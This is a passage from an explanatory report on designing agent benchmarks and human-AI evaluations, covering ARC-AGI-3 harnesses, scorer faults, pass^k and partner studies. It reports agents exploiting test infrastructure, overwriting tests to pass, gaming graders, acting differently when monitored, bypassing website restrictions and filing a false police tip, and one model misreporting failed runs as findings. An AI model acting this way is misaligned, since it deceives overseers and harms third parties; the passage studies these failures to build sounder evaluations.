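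ARC Prize replied that standard settings keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize has since started reporting two scores. One comes from the standard harness, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other comes from a harness that uses the provider's own memory management features.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
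|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The GPT-6 figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC Prize's *Results* page lists the 100% from November 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure for the standard harness in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The *Results* page also lists the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. That score presumably comes from an adapted harness, since Mowshowitz gives 79% for the standard one in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. If so, which model scores higher depends on the harness, because Fable leads by nine points on the standard one and trails by two on the adapted one.

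Mixing the two columns also exaggerates progress. On the standard harness, the score rose 55 points from GPT-5.6 in July to GPT-6 in September, but comparing GPT-5.6's 7.8% with GPT-6's 99.9% makes the rise look like 92 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes OpenAI announcing the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on the 99.9%.

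The choice of harness can also distort comparisons between reasoning settings. GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness, depending on its reasoning setting, which makes reasoning effort look very important. It scored at least 96.7% at every setting on the adapted harness, although scores that close to the maximum leave little room for a difference.

Entrants can raise their scores further by building their own harness. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the same public games with this harness. Part of that score came from rerunning, at a higher reasoning setting, every game that scored below 80 and keeping the better result. An agent that solves a game half the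 time would solve it three quarters of the time if it could keep the better of two attempts.

Organisers who want to compare models usually run them all in the same harness. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) does this for 191 long tasks, giving every model the same tools, so that differences in how they work come from the models. A shared harness still favours some models over others. For example, one that deletes reasoning does the most damage to models trained to rely on it. It therefore makes sense to run at least the leading models in their providers' recommended set-ups as well, and to publish both rankings if they differ. A company choosing a product should test it with the harness that comes with the product.

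### Hidden tasks and a clean start

τ-bench's tasks are public, so developers can tune their agents to them. ARC Prize keeps some games back, and on the standard harness GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% was for these hidden games, against 13.3% for the public ones. Tuning could explain the gap, but so could harder games. An organiser can separate the two explanations by writing all the tasks first and then assigning them to the public and hidden sets at random.

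A running agent may be able to reach the answers even when the tasks are hidden from its developers. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten widely used agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* and found an example in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. The agent could read and write files on the machine that held the scorer's tests. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but the agent could list and overwrite its contents without the password. It could therefore replace each test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. The simplest protection is to copy the tests onto the machine only after the agent has stopped, or to move the agent's work to a different machine for scoring.

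Every episode also has to begin in the same state. If the agent cancels a flight in one episode and the next customer wants to change that flight, the second task becomes impossible, and the score depends on task order. τ-bench stores its databases as files, so the harness can reload them for each episode. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that customers in the telecom part of tau2-bench have their own tools. The harness therefore has to restore whatever the customer changed as well.

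Incomplete resets can expose answers. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write programs for graphics chips, left the correct results in the chip's memory, where a submitted program could find them by reading outside the memory assigned to it. To check a reset, the organiser can run one scripted episode on a fresh machine, run it again after a hundred other episodes, and compare the final states.

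### Limits on steps, time and money

τ-bench stops an episode after 30 agent actions, counting both tool calls and messages. Without some limit, an agent in a loop would never finish. But a tight limit favours agents that guess over agents that check, so the organiser should record why each episode ended and report how many reached the limit. If many did, a pilot run with twice the allowance will show whether those agents were failing or merely slow. Limits on time are harder to apply fairly than limits on steps because a commercial model's speed depends on how busy its provider is.

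Limiting the number of attempts also matters. Yao and colleagues excluded methods in which an agent fails, reflects on the failure and tries again, because an agent serving a real customer gets only one chance.

Evaluators should distinguish faults in the testing setup from the agent's mistakes. Agents in WebArena, a benchmark with simulated websites, failed some tasks because the sites limited how often the agents could send requests. If only one tool call in a hundred fails for reasons unrelated to the agent, 26% of episodes with 30 calls will have at least one such failure. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the harness detect an interrupted service and halt the evaluation, so that the fault isn't scored as the agent's mistake.

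### A sealed network or the live web

Live websites make a test realistic, but they change. In OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had stopped working by the 2025 audit. The sites had new layouts, addresses or functions, and the scorer relied on parts of pages that no longer existed. These faults lowered a leading open-source agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

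An agent with live access can also do harm outside the test. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

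Since those agents got around restrictions, the network has to block real sites, because a line in the prompt telling the agent to leave them alone isn't enough. The agent's machine should be able to reach only the tools and local copies of sites that the task needs. If the agent uses a commercial model, the harness should call it from a separate machine. The organiser should log blocked requests, because they show what the agent would have done. If the claim being tested is about the live web, the tester can use throwaway accounts and have a person approve anything that submits a form, sends a message or spends money.

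Evaluators also need to check the connections inside the sealed area. One type of task in CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, requires the agent to trick a website into contacting a forbidden server. The agent's machine was on the same internal network as that server, so the agent could contact it directly. The researchers became suspicious because agents passed these tasks every time. Closing the route lowered success rates by 10%.

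### Repeating each task

The same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, as the results on SWE-bench showed. In τ-bench, the language model that plays the customer also adds variation because it words its requests differently each time. The average over repeated runs estimates the chance of success on one attempt. A company that handles the same request thousands of times also needs to know how often the agent succeeds in every run of a task.

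Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this, pass^k ("pass hat k"). It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent runs of a task, averaged over the tasks. If the tester runs a task $n$ times and $c$ of the runs succeed, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ runs, and the numerator is the number of those choices in which every run succeeded. For 6 successes in 8 runs, pass^1 is 6/8, or 0.75. There are 70 ways to choose four runs out of eight and 15 ways to choose four of the six successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21.

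Computing $0.75^4 \approx 0.32$ instead gives an overestimate on average. A measured success rate depends partly on luck, and a rate that is too high by chance raises the fourth power more than a rate that is too low by the same amount reduces it.

An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. It suits tasks such as programming, where a developer can generate several solutions and keep one that passes the tests. For the same 6 successes in 8 runs, the two measures diverge quickly as $k$ increases.

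| $k$ | pass^k: all succeed | pass@k: at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |

Two agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^k. If one solves three quarters of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, its pass^4 is 0.75. If the other has a 75% chance of solving each task on every attempt, its pass^4 is 0.32. The first agent is easier to deploy, because the company can have a person handle the tasks that the agent always fails.

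GPT-4o, the best model in the original τ-bench experiments, solved 61% of retail tasks on average, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance of solving each task, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. A tester needs at least $k$ runs per task to estimate pass^k, and preferably more, because with exactly $k$ runs a single failure makes the estimate for that task zero.

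### Scoring the end state, the path or both

Comparing the final database with the expected one is fast, requires little judgment, and lets the agent take any route to the result. But the task's author has to make sure that only one end state is correct. If the instruction doesn't specify how the customer wants to pay, for example, the simulated customer may choose a card in one run and a gift card in the next, and the scorer will fail one of the runs.

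To deal with this, Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction, then repeatedly ran an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, read the trajectory and fixed any ambiguity. They then ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those that the agent rarely or never solved. Some errors remained. They examined 40 failed episodes from GPT-4o and attributed 4 to a typo or an ambiguity in the instruction. Counting those 4 as successes would have raised GPT-4o's score from 65% to 69% in the sample the failures came from. They also acknowledge that using one model to help tune the tasks may have biased the benchmark.

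Scoring only the end state misses some mistakes. An agent that returns the water bottle without asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's policy but still gets full marks. An agent that read out another customer's address would also get full marks, because reading leaves the database unchanged. A later section describes how often people disagree with this kind of scorer.

Scoring the path can catch such failures. *Beyond Task Success* scores efficiency as well as accuracy. For each task, people drew up a graph of all the evidence that an agent might legitimately need, and the scorer credits a tool call if it obtains some of that evidence or sets up another call that does. As with recordings of human drivers, a scorer may penalise a good route that its author didn't think of. Xuan and colleagues find that most interactive benchmarks record the path but score only whether the agent reached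 the goal, and that very few measure whether it recovered from mistakes.

For most purposes, a sensible compromise is to judge success by the end state and add a few firm rules about the steps the agent takes, such as "the customer confirmed before any change". The organiser should report violations of those rules separately, because an average that mixes them with successes could give the same score to a slow agent and a dangerous one.

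Having a coding assistant write the scorer is risky. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) had assistants write evaluation code for 20 agents. Without special guidance, the code ran only 30% of the time. Some programs that did run gave every episode the same score, used invented data, or took the agent's own output as the correct answer. Several assistants planned to assess meaning but then wrote programs that counted keywords. With detailed instructions and templates, 65% of the evaluations ran and produced meaningful results at the first attempt, up from 17.5%. Newer assistants may do better, but any scorer can be checked quickly by running it on a few trajectories that are known to be good and a few that are known to be bad.

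### Faults in the scorer

Zhu and colleagues audited ten benchmarks and found that seven could pass unsuccessful work or fail successful work, and that seven had tasks with shortcuts or obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. τ-bench had both problems. The do-nothing agent that Caban mentions comes from this audit. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, compared with 35% for the agent built on GPT-4o, and 6% of the retail tasks.

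The audit traced these passes to deliberately impossible requests, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, which the agent should refuse. For another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the scorer searches the agent's messages for text copied from the database, so an agent that sends the customer the entire database passes them.

One fix is to require the agent to look up the booking and tell the customer why it can't make the change. Another is to pair each impossible task with a nearly identical possible one and give credit only for getting both right. An agent that does nothing then fails every pair, as does one that always agrees.

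CVE-Bench had a similar fault. Attackers can extract information from a database by making it pause with a SLEEP command and timing the response. The scorer checked whether the word "SLEEP" appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. This inflated scores by 32.5%. KernelBench tested each program on random numbers but never varied the size or layout of the data, and it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

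Grading with a language model instead of a rule introduces different faults. WebArena's model judge accepted an empty reply as correct on tasks whose right answer was "N/A". Strong agents may find such weaknesses on their own. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will score highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

A scoring formula that looks reasonable can also be faulty. Bench2Drive, the set of driving routes in the CARLA simulator, scores each system's comfort by counting the one-second segments of a drive in which acceleration, turning and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) all stay within limits. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between this score and how long each of eight systems had stood still.

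A stationary car passes every comfort check. If a car drives for 40 seconds, fails the check in 20 of them, and then waits behind an obstacle for 60, it scores 80%. A car that finishes the route in 50 seconds and fails in 15 drives more smoothly but scores only 70%. Errors in the code, including a wrong sampling rate and wrong units for angles, also caused segments of normal driving to fail. Correcting these errors wasn't enough, because the formula still rewarded standing still. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues measured comfort per metre driven, the correlation fell to 0.06. Earlier evaluations had also reported that better driving reduced comfort, but with the new measure this trade-off was no longer detectable among systems driving at similar speeds.

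Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also found two problems in the harness. The tested systems plan a path, and Bench2Drive's controller turns the path into steering. Under certain conditions, the controller ignores the plan and steers towards the next point on the route. In some scenarios it did this more than half the time. The harness also placed those points much farther ahead than they were in the training data. The team corrected both problems and reran two well-known systems on ten routes.

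| Driving score, 0–100 | Default harness | Controller follows the plan | Route points also match training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 | 26.1 |
| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 | 59.3 |
| Constant speed, no use of sensors | 48.6 | – | – |

In the default harness, the two systems were nearly tied, but much of UniAD's score came from the controller. The last row is the most useful for a designer because it shows that a program that ignored its sensors and steered along the route came within five points of both systems. This strongly suggests that the score reflected something other than their driving. Ten routes are too few to take small differences seriously, but UniAD's drop of 34 points is large. Wang and colleagues compared static scores with driving scores from Bench2Drive, so the controller may have contributed to those driving scores too.

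### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may follow rules more carefully than it would in real use, or it may look for a way to satisfy the scorer without doing the task. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) discuss both in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies. For the first, they point to experiments that compare a model's behaviour in monitored and unmonitored conditions. For the second, they cite cases reported by the evaluation organisation METR in which leading models exploited the test's infrastructure or its visible test cases. They treat these as examples from particular set-ups, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is, so there is no general figure for adjusting a score.

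An organiser can measure whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test by preparing two versions of the same tasks that differ only in their clues. In one, customers have names like "test_user_4", prices are round numbers, and the prompt mentions an evaluation. The other uses realistic records and doesn't mention an evaluation. If the agent breaks the policy more often in the realistic version, its score on an ordinary test is probably too favourable. With one run of each of τ-bench's 165 tasks in each version, a difference of up to about 11 percentage points could be due to chance, so detecting small effects requires repeated runs. It is also worth searching the logs for remarks such as "this looks like a test", but finding none doesn't rule out that the agent recognised the test, because some providers hide a model's reasoning.

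### Checks before release

The failures above would mostly have shown up in a few inexpensive runs.

| Run | Expected score | If the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing | Near 0 | The scorer may be passing the starting state |
| An agent that takes random valid actions | Near 0 | The tasks may be guessable |
| An agent without the ability in question | Well below a normal agent | The score may reflect some other ability |
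| A scripted correct solution | 100% | A task or the scorer is broken |
| People | High | Instructions may be unclear or tasks impossible |

The idle and random agents reveal different faults. On τ-bench's impossible airline tasks, a random agent would probably score worse than an idle one, because an agent that makes any change to the database fails the task. An organiser who ran only the random agent could miss that an agent can pass these tasks by doing nothing.

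For the third check, Yao and colleagues removed the written policy from the agent's prompt. GPT-4o's score on airline tasks fell from 33% to 11%, so following the policy matters there. On retail tasks, it fell only from 61% to 57%. The retail score therefore says little about whether an agent can follow a company's rules, since common sense gets it most of the way. (GPT-3.5, a weaker model, hardly lost anything on the airline tasks, from 10.8% to 9.6%, presumably because it had made little use of the policy in the first place.)

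A claim that an agent has reached "human level" should specify which human baseline it uses. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on ARC-AGI-3 and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This excludes people who gave up, so a score of 100% describes a successful player rather than a typical one. OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. The people should also have the same information and tools as the agent. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness where it could write and execute code, it treated the result separately because the human testers had no such help, not even a notepad.

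Someone has to read the logs after these runs. A useful log records every observation, action, message and change of state, along with the final state, any errors, the reason the episode ended, and the versions of the model and harness. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays of two models that both scored below 1%. That analysis prompted OpenAI to examine its own model's attempts, which is how it found the deleted reasoning.

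Readers of the logs should sample successes and failures separately. Unclear instructions and broken tools show up among the failures, while shortcuts such as an overwritten test show up among the successes, which people are less inclined to check. If a fault affects one in 20 of a group's episodes, a random sample of 59 logs from that group has a 95% chance of including at least one example. If the fault is in the scorer, the organiser can rescore the saved logs, as Aghajanzadeh and colleagues plan to let others do for Bench2Drive's comfort scores. If it is in the harness or the environment, the organiser has to rerun the episodes, because the agent would have met different situations without the fault.

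## Pairing an agent with live human partners

A simulated environment can run the same task a hundred times, but it can't show how an agent copes with people who misread its messages, lose patience or learn to work around its faults. To claim that an agent works well with people, testers need at least some sessions with real ones. They can't repeat a session exactly if they find a mistake in the setup, so they have to make most of their decisions before the first participant arrives.

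Suppose an airline has two versions of a booking agent, A and B, and wants to know which one to offer its customers.

### Roles and tasks

The airline needs human partners because what customers say to the agent will change what it does. The airline can also ask the partners to rate the agent, since people who dislike an assistant may stop using it. But a partner can't see whether the agent charged the right fee or altered somebody else's booking. The airline can check that in the database, or have judges read the saved session without knowing which version of the agent produced it.

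The airline also has to decide where the requests come from. If it assigns them ("move your flight to the 14th and spend no more than £50"), both agents face the same requests and the scorer knows the right result. The participant isn't going to fly, though, and may accept a wrong booking that a real passenger would catch. People who bring their own requests care about them and know the details, but then every session has a different task, and often only the participant can say whether it went well.

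*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) combined the two. In the study, 146 people held 2,124 conversations with chatbots to plan trips, meals, gifts or how to learn a new skill. Each person got a random task with some details fixed, such as the destination and length of a trip. But participants described their own tastes and habits, decided for themselves when they had finished, and could swap a task that seemed unrealistic or didn't fit their experience. The airline could allow swaps too, but only before the participant starts talking to the agent. Someone who swaps halfway through may be doing so because the agent is handling the task badly, and the results would then leave out that failure.

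### Recruiting and briefing participants

Participants should resemble the agent's future users, and they should understand the session well enough that their failures provide evidence about the agent. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, studied people playing Hanabi with AI partners. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints. Participants first watched a video of the rules and answered questions about pictures of the game. They saw an explanation after each answer, and those who got too many wrong could not continue.

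This screening took place before anyone met an agent, so it could not remove more people from one agent's group than from another's. The airline should also screen people beforehand, using an easy test. If it accepts only people who already understand fare rules, it will exclude the customers who most need help.

Instructions should explain the task and the controls without hinting at what the tester hopes to find. The airline, for example, shouldn't call either version its "new, improved assistant". The participants in *CooT* (2025) cooked onion soup with AI partners in Overcooked, a kitchen video game. Their instructions covered the keys, the recipe and the goal of serving as many orders as possible. The instructions also said that they would meet seven agents, but not how the agents differed. Participants played an unscored warm-up first. Siu and colleagues likewise excluded the first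 of each player's four games with an agent from the analysis. They also gave players a button for marking a partner's move as "questionable" and deliberately gave no examples of such a move.

Pay can encourage participants to take an artificial task seriously. Siu and colleagues paid $5, plus a dollar for each point of a player's average score, up to $30 in total. But when the score also depends on the agent, people who happen to get a bad partner earn less and may rate the agent lower for that reason. Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, ran into this problem with an image-guessing game, so they put most of the money into a base payment of $5 per session and limited the bonuses to $3.

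### Assigning the agents

Once a participant has passed the test and agreed to start, the server should randomly assign agent A or B and save the choice, so that a participant who disconnects and returns gets the same agent.

Each person can work with one agent or with several. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) paired each of 60 people with one of three agents, so experience with one agent couldn't affect how anybody played with another. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), each of 29 people played three games with one agent and three with another. The second design usually needs fewer people, because a strong player raises both agents' scores, and it lets participants say which partner they preferred.

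Its weakness is that people improve with practice. Scores in the 2021 experiment were significantly higher in the second set of games ($p = 0.009$), so an agent that everyone played with first would have looked worse than it was. The researchers balanced the order so that each agent came first about equally often. Balancing works if practice helps both agents equally, but it doesn't fully correct the comparison if people learn more from one agent than from the other, or if one leaves them too annoyed to try. The airline can check for this by comparing A and B on first sessions only.

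Participants in both Hanabi experiments knew their partners only as the first and second bot. A conversational agent is harder to disguise. The airline should give both versions the same name, greeting and screen layout, and keep the staff who supervise sessions from knowing which is which. If one version is slower, the airline should leave the delay in, because customers will experience it too.

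Live pairing also produces faults unrelated to either agent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues needed a queue of waiting workers, software to connect each one to the agent, and another queue for the agent's replies. In the 2025 Hanabi experiment, server trouble lost the scores of 4 of the 245 people who finished, too few to matter much. The airline should write its rules for handling faults before seeing any results. A crash or an endless wait caused by the agent counts as the agent's failure. If the platform loses a session for an unrelated reason, the airline recruits another person for the same agent. If the cause is unclear, it keeps the session as unfinished and checks whether the conclusion depends on how it treats such sessions.

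### People who leave before the end

Suppose 100 people start a session with each version.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 100 | 100 |
| Finished | 95 | 70 |
| Succeeded | 57 | 46 |
| Success among those who finished | 60% | 66% |
| Success among those who started | 57% | 46% |

B leads by 6 points among finishers, but A leads by 11 among starters. Random assignment made the two groups of starters alike, apart from chance differences, but it doesn't ensure that the finishers are alike, because 30 people left B and only 5 left A. If those who left B had the hardest requests or the least patience, B's 70 finishers were easier to serve than A's 95.

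For a company that has to serve everyone who contacts it, the success rate among everyone who started is the better figure. It counts everyone who left as a failure, which may be unfair to B, since some people may have got what they wanted and closed the window. If none of A's five leavers succeeded, B would match A if 11 of its 30 did. If all five succeeded, B would need 16. The airline can check its database to see how many of these bookings were changed, and it can send a one-line question to the people who left.

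With 100 starters each, A's 11-point lead has a 95% interval from about −3 to +25, so the airline can't yet say which agent succeeds more often. The difference in drop-out is much clearer. B's drop-out rate was 25 points higher than A's, with an interval from about 15 to 35. An analysis of only the people who finished would have left this difference out.

Dropouts also distort ratings. Suppose 5% of A's partners and 30% of B's leave early, and all of them would have given a 2 out of 7. If those who finish give A an average of 5.0 and B 5.5, the averages over everyone who started would be 4.85 for A and 4.45 for B. Asking for a rating halfway through the session, or asking a single question when someone closes the window, captures some of the dropouts' opinions.

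In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' study, only 76.7% of the crowd workers who started the ten-game session completed it. The researchers kept the data from the 56 completed sessions and discarded the rest, which implies about 17 unfinished sessions. They don't give the completion rate for each agent, so a reader can't tell whether people quit more often with one agent than another. Unfinished games can also bias records from ordinary play. According to *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), people playing online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, so good games are overrepresented among the finished ones.

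### When ratings and results disagree

The airline should record whether the booking was correct separately from what the customer thought of the agent. The two measures can diverge widely, even in the game Hanabi, where a partner's charm can't influence anyone. A Hanabi team earns a point for each card it plays correctly, up to 25.

The 2021 experiment paired people with two agents, SmartBot and Other-Play. SmartBot followed handwritten rules based on common human conventions. Other-Play was designed to cooperate with unfamiliar partners and had learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts to the resulting scores. Team scores did not differ significantly between the two agents ($p = 0.709$), though 29 participants were too few to show that the scores were equal. When comparing the agents, participants preferred SmartBot on every question about trust, understanding,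 reliability and skill.

Three players reached 24 points in at least one game with Other-Play. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One participant complained about Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

The 2025 experiment extended this to 241 people and eight agents, with each person playing two of them. Some learned agents from a different family, Off-Belief, received some of the highest ratings, so people in 2021 had not objected to learned agents in general. SmartBot and Other-Play received similar teamwork ratings. The researchers say this largely supports the 2021 result, but the 2021 participants had clearly preferred SmartBot. A different mix of players may explain the change, since novices in 2021 had rated the two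 agents about equally and experienced players had been much harsher on Other-Play.

The finding that scores predict ratings poorly did hold up. The correlation between a team's score and the player's teamwork rating was 0.35, and it fell to 0.20 without an agent that moved at random and that almost everyone disliked. At 0.20, score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger, because each player's score came from only three games and so depended partly on the luck of the deck.

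The "questionable" button helps to explain the ratings. In 43% of the cases where players pressed it after their partner played a card, the partner already knew that the card could not be played. Players seem to have noticed obvious blunders even when they made little difference to the final score. A customer may react similarly when an agent asks for the same booking reference twice. The airline could add such a button and read the sessions where people pressed it, and those where a correct booking got a poor rating or a wrong one got a good rating.

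Answers to individual questions can also mislead. The 2021 participants did not favour either agent on mental workload, but their comments indicate that Other-Play was often easy to work with because they had given up trying to cooperate with it.

### What AI partners miss

Testing an agent with other AI agents is far cheaper than recruiting people, and many agents in this field learned by playing with copies of themselves. Siu and colleagues' 2021 paper lists published Hanabi scores for several of these agents.

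| Average score out of 25 | With a copy of itself | With AI agents it had not trained with | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD+AUX | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The scores come from experiments under different conditions, and the tests with people were small and used only two arrangements of the deck. Even so, the drop is large, and it differs between the two agents. Their scores are almost equal when each plays with copies of itself, 1.4 points apart with unfamiliar AI agents, and 6.6 points apart with people. Two copies of an agent can develop a private code that a person doesn't understand, such as giving a hint about colour to mean "discard your fifth card".

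Carroll and colleagues examined the same problem in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks fill pots with onions, wait for the soup, plate it and serve it, often in a kitchen where they get in each other's way. Two of the agents the team tested had trained only with AI partners, one with copies of itself and one within a varied group of agents. A third had trained with a simple model of human play, built from recordings of only about eight games between people in each kitchen. Each of the 60 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, played in all five kitchens with one of these agents.

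The agent trained with the human model earned significantly more with people than either of the others. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best of the others in the remaining two. The other agents had picked up rigid habits. In one kitchen with two pots, the agent trained with copies of itself used only the top pot, so it waited for its human partner to collect soup there while the partner was filling the bottom one.

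The agents that had trained only with AI did much worse than the third agent when paired with a program that imitated human players, but the gap was smaller with real people. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because the participants learned their partner's habits. In a cramped kitchen, for example, those agents kept taking the same route to the serving counter even when somebody was in the way, and people learned to stand elsewhere. Testing with the program therefore underestimated how well the agents did with people, and testing with a copy of the agent overestimated it.

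A later study of the same game, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), used live partners for this reason. In one kitchen, 25 people played with four agents, and only CoMeDi scored higher on average than an expert human partner ($p = 0.045$). This is weak evidence that CoMeDi plays better than a human. If all four agents were exactly as good as the expert, four independent comparisons would have a 19% chance of producing at least one $p$-value below 0.05.

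The image-guessing experiment by Chattopadhyay and colleagues shows less than it first appears to, though it is often cited as a warning. In their game, GuessWhich, an agent sees a secret image, and a person asks it nine questions and then guesses from a set of similar images until they find the right one. Earlier researchers had trained a pair of bots, one asking and one answering, first on human conversations and then by having them talk to each other. The second stage moved the secret image from about 1,000th to about 500th in the questioner's ranking of roughly 10,000 images.

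Chattopadhyay and colleagues then put people in the questioner's place. Twenty-eight people played ten games each with the original answerer, and another 28 did the same with the further-trained one. The first group needed 6.86 guesses on average and the second 7.19, a difference that was not significant ($p = 0.44$). The two groups also gave their answerers similar ratings for accuracy, fluency and four other qualities. The researchers concluded that progress measured in games between AIs did not seem to predict progress with people.

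They also had bots play the new game, and the averages point to a narrower conclusion.

| Who asked the questions | Guesses with the original answerer | Guesses with the further-trained answerer |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| The original questioner bot | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| The further-trained questioner bot | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Training both bots reduced the number of guesses from 5.6 to 4.7, but nearly all of that came from the questioner, the bot that people replaced. Changing only the answerer saved 0.3 guesses with one questioner bot and none with the other, so there was hardly any improvement for people to benefit from. The experiment with people also couldn't have ruled out a saving that small, since the reported margins imply that the further-trained answerer could have saved them up to about 0.4 guesses or added up to 1.1. The pair's result was a poor guide to the value of the answerer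 alone. Tests with bots alone could have shown this, so a tester who reads that an AI team has improved should first find out which member improved.

All these early results come from small neural networks, each trained for a single game or task, whereas today's language models are trained on vast amounts of human writing. The sizes of the gaps are therefore weak evidence about current systems. The mechanism could still affect an agent that a developer has tuned for months against the same artificial partner.

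### Groups without the agent

Comparing A with B can show which is better, but not whether either helps. To claim that its agent helps customers change their bookings, the airline needs a third group that gets the same tasks, time and pay but no agent. It also has to specify what this group uses instead, because an agent may be better than a confusing website but worse than a telephone clerk. In Bean and colleagues' medical study, the group without an agent used whatever they would normally use at home.

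*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) applied this design to laboratory work. In a randomised trial, 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory, some of them with help from AI models of mid-2025. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Without the comparison group, readers could easily have credited the models with every task the assisted novices completed. The help may still have had a modest benefit that a trial of 153 people was too small to detect. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the trial is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence of what current models can do for a novice.

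Participants in such a trial know whether they have an assistant, which makes their own opinions less trustworthy, because people who receive a new tool may expect to do well. Whoever marks the outcome should therefore not know which group a person was in.

Another comparison group has a human in the agent's role, which gives the agent's ratings a reference point. An average of 4.5 out of 7 would be disappointing for an agent if human partners averaged 6, but impressive if they averaged 4. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) developed questionnaires about cooperation with AI and automated systems using data from 409 people in three studies. In one study, 94 people each played six rounds of Hanabi: two with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one.

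### Judging finished work

Some agents produce a report, chart or program without needing a human partner. People can then just judge the result, which makes the evaluation much easier to run because nobody has to be online at a particular moment.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the same list of requirements they would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average.

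By that standard, 65% is a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of those tasks if an employee had submitted them. The percentage also doesn't show how serious a fault is. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them so little room to respond that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A checklist might deduct a few points for that, but a reader who trusted Astra's report would reach a false conclusion.

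The next round, in November, shows that hand grading can be worth the effort because it can reveal differences that a benchmark index misses. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports results for six models. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Fable averaged 82% against the staff standard and Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models met the full standard on any task.

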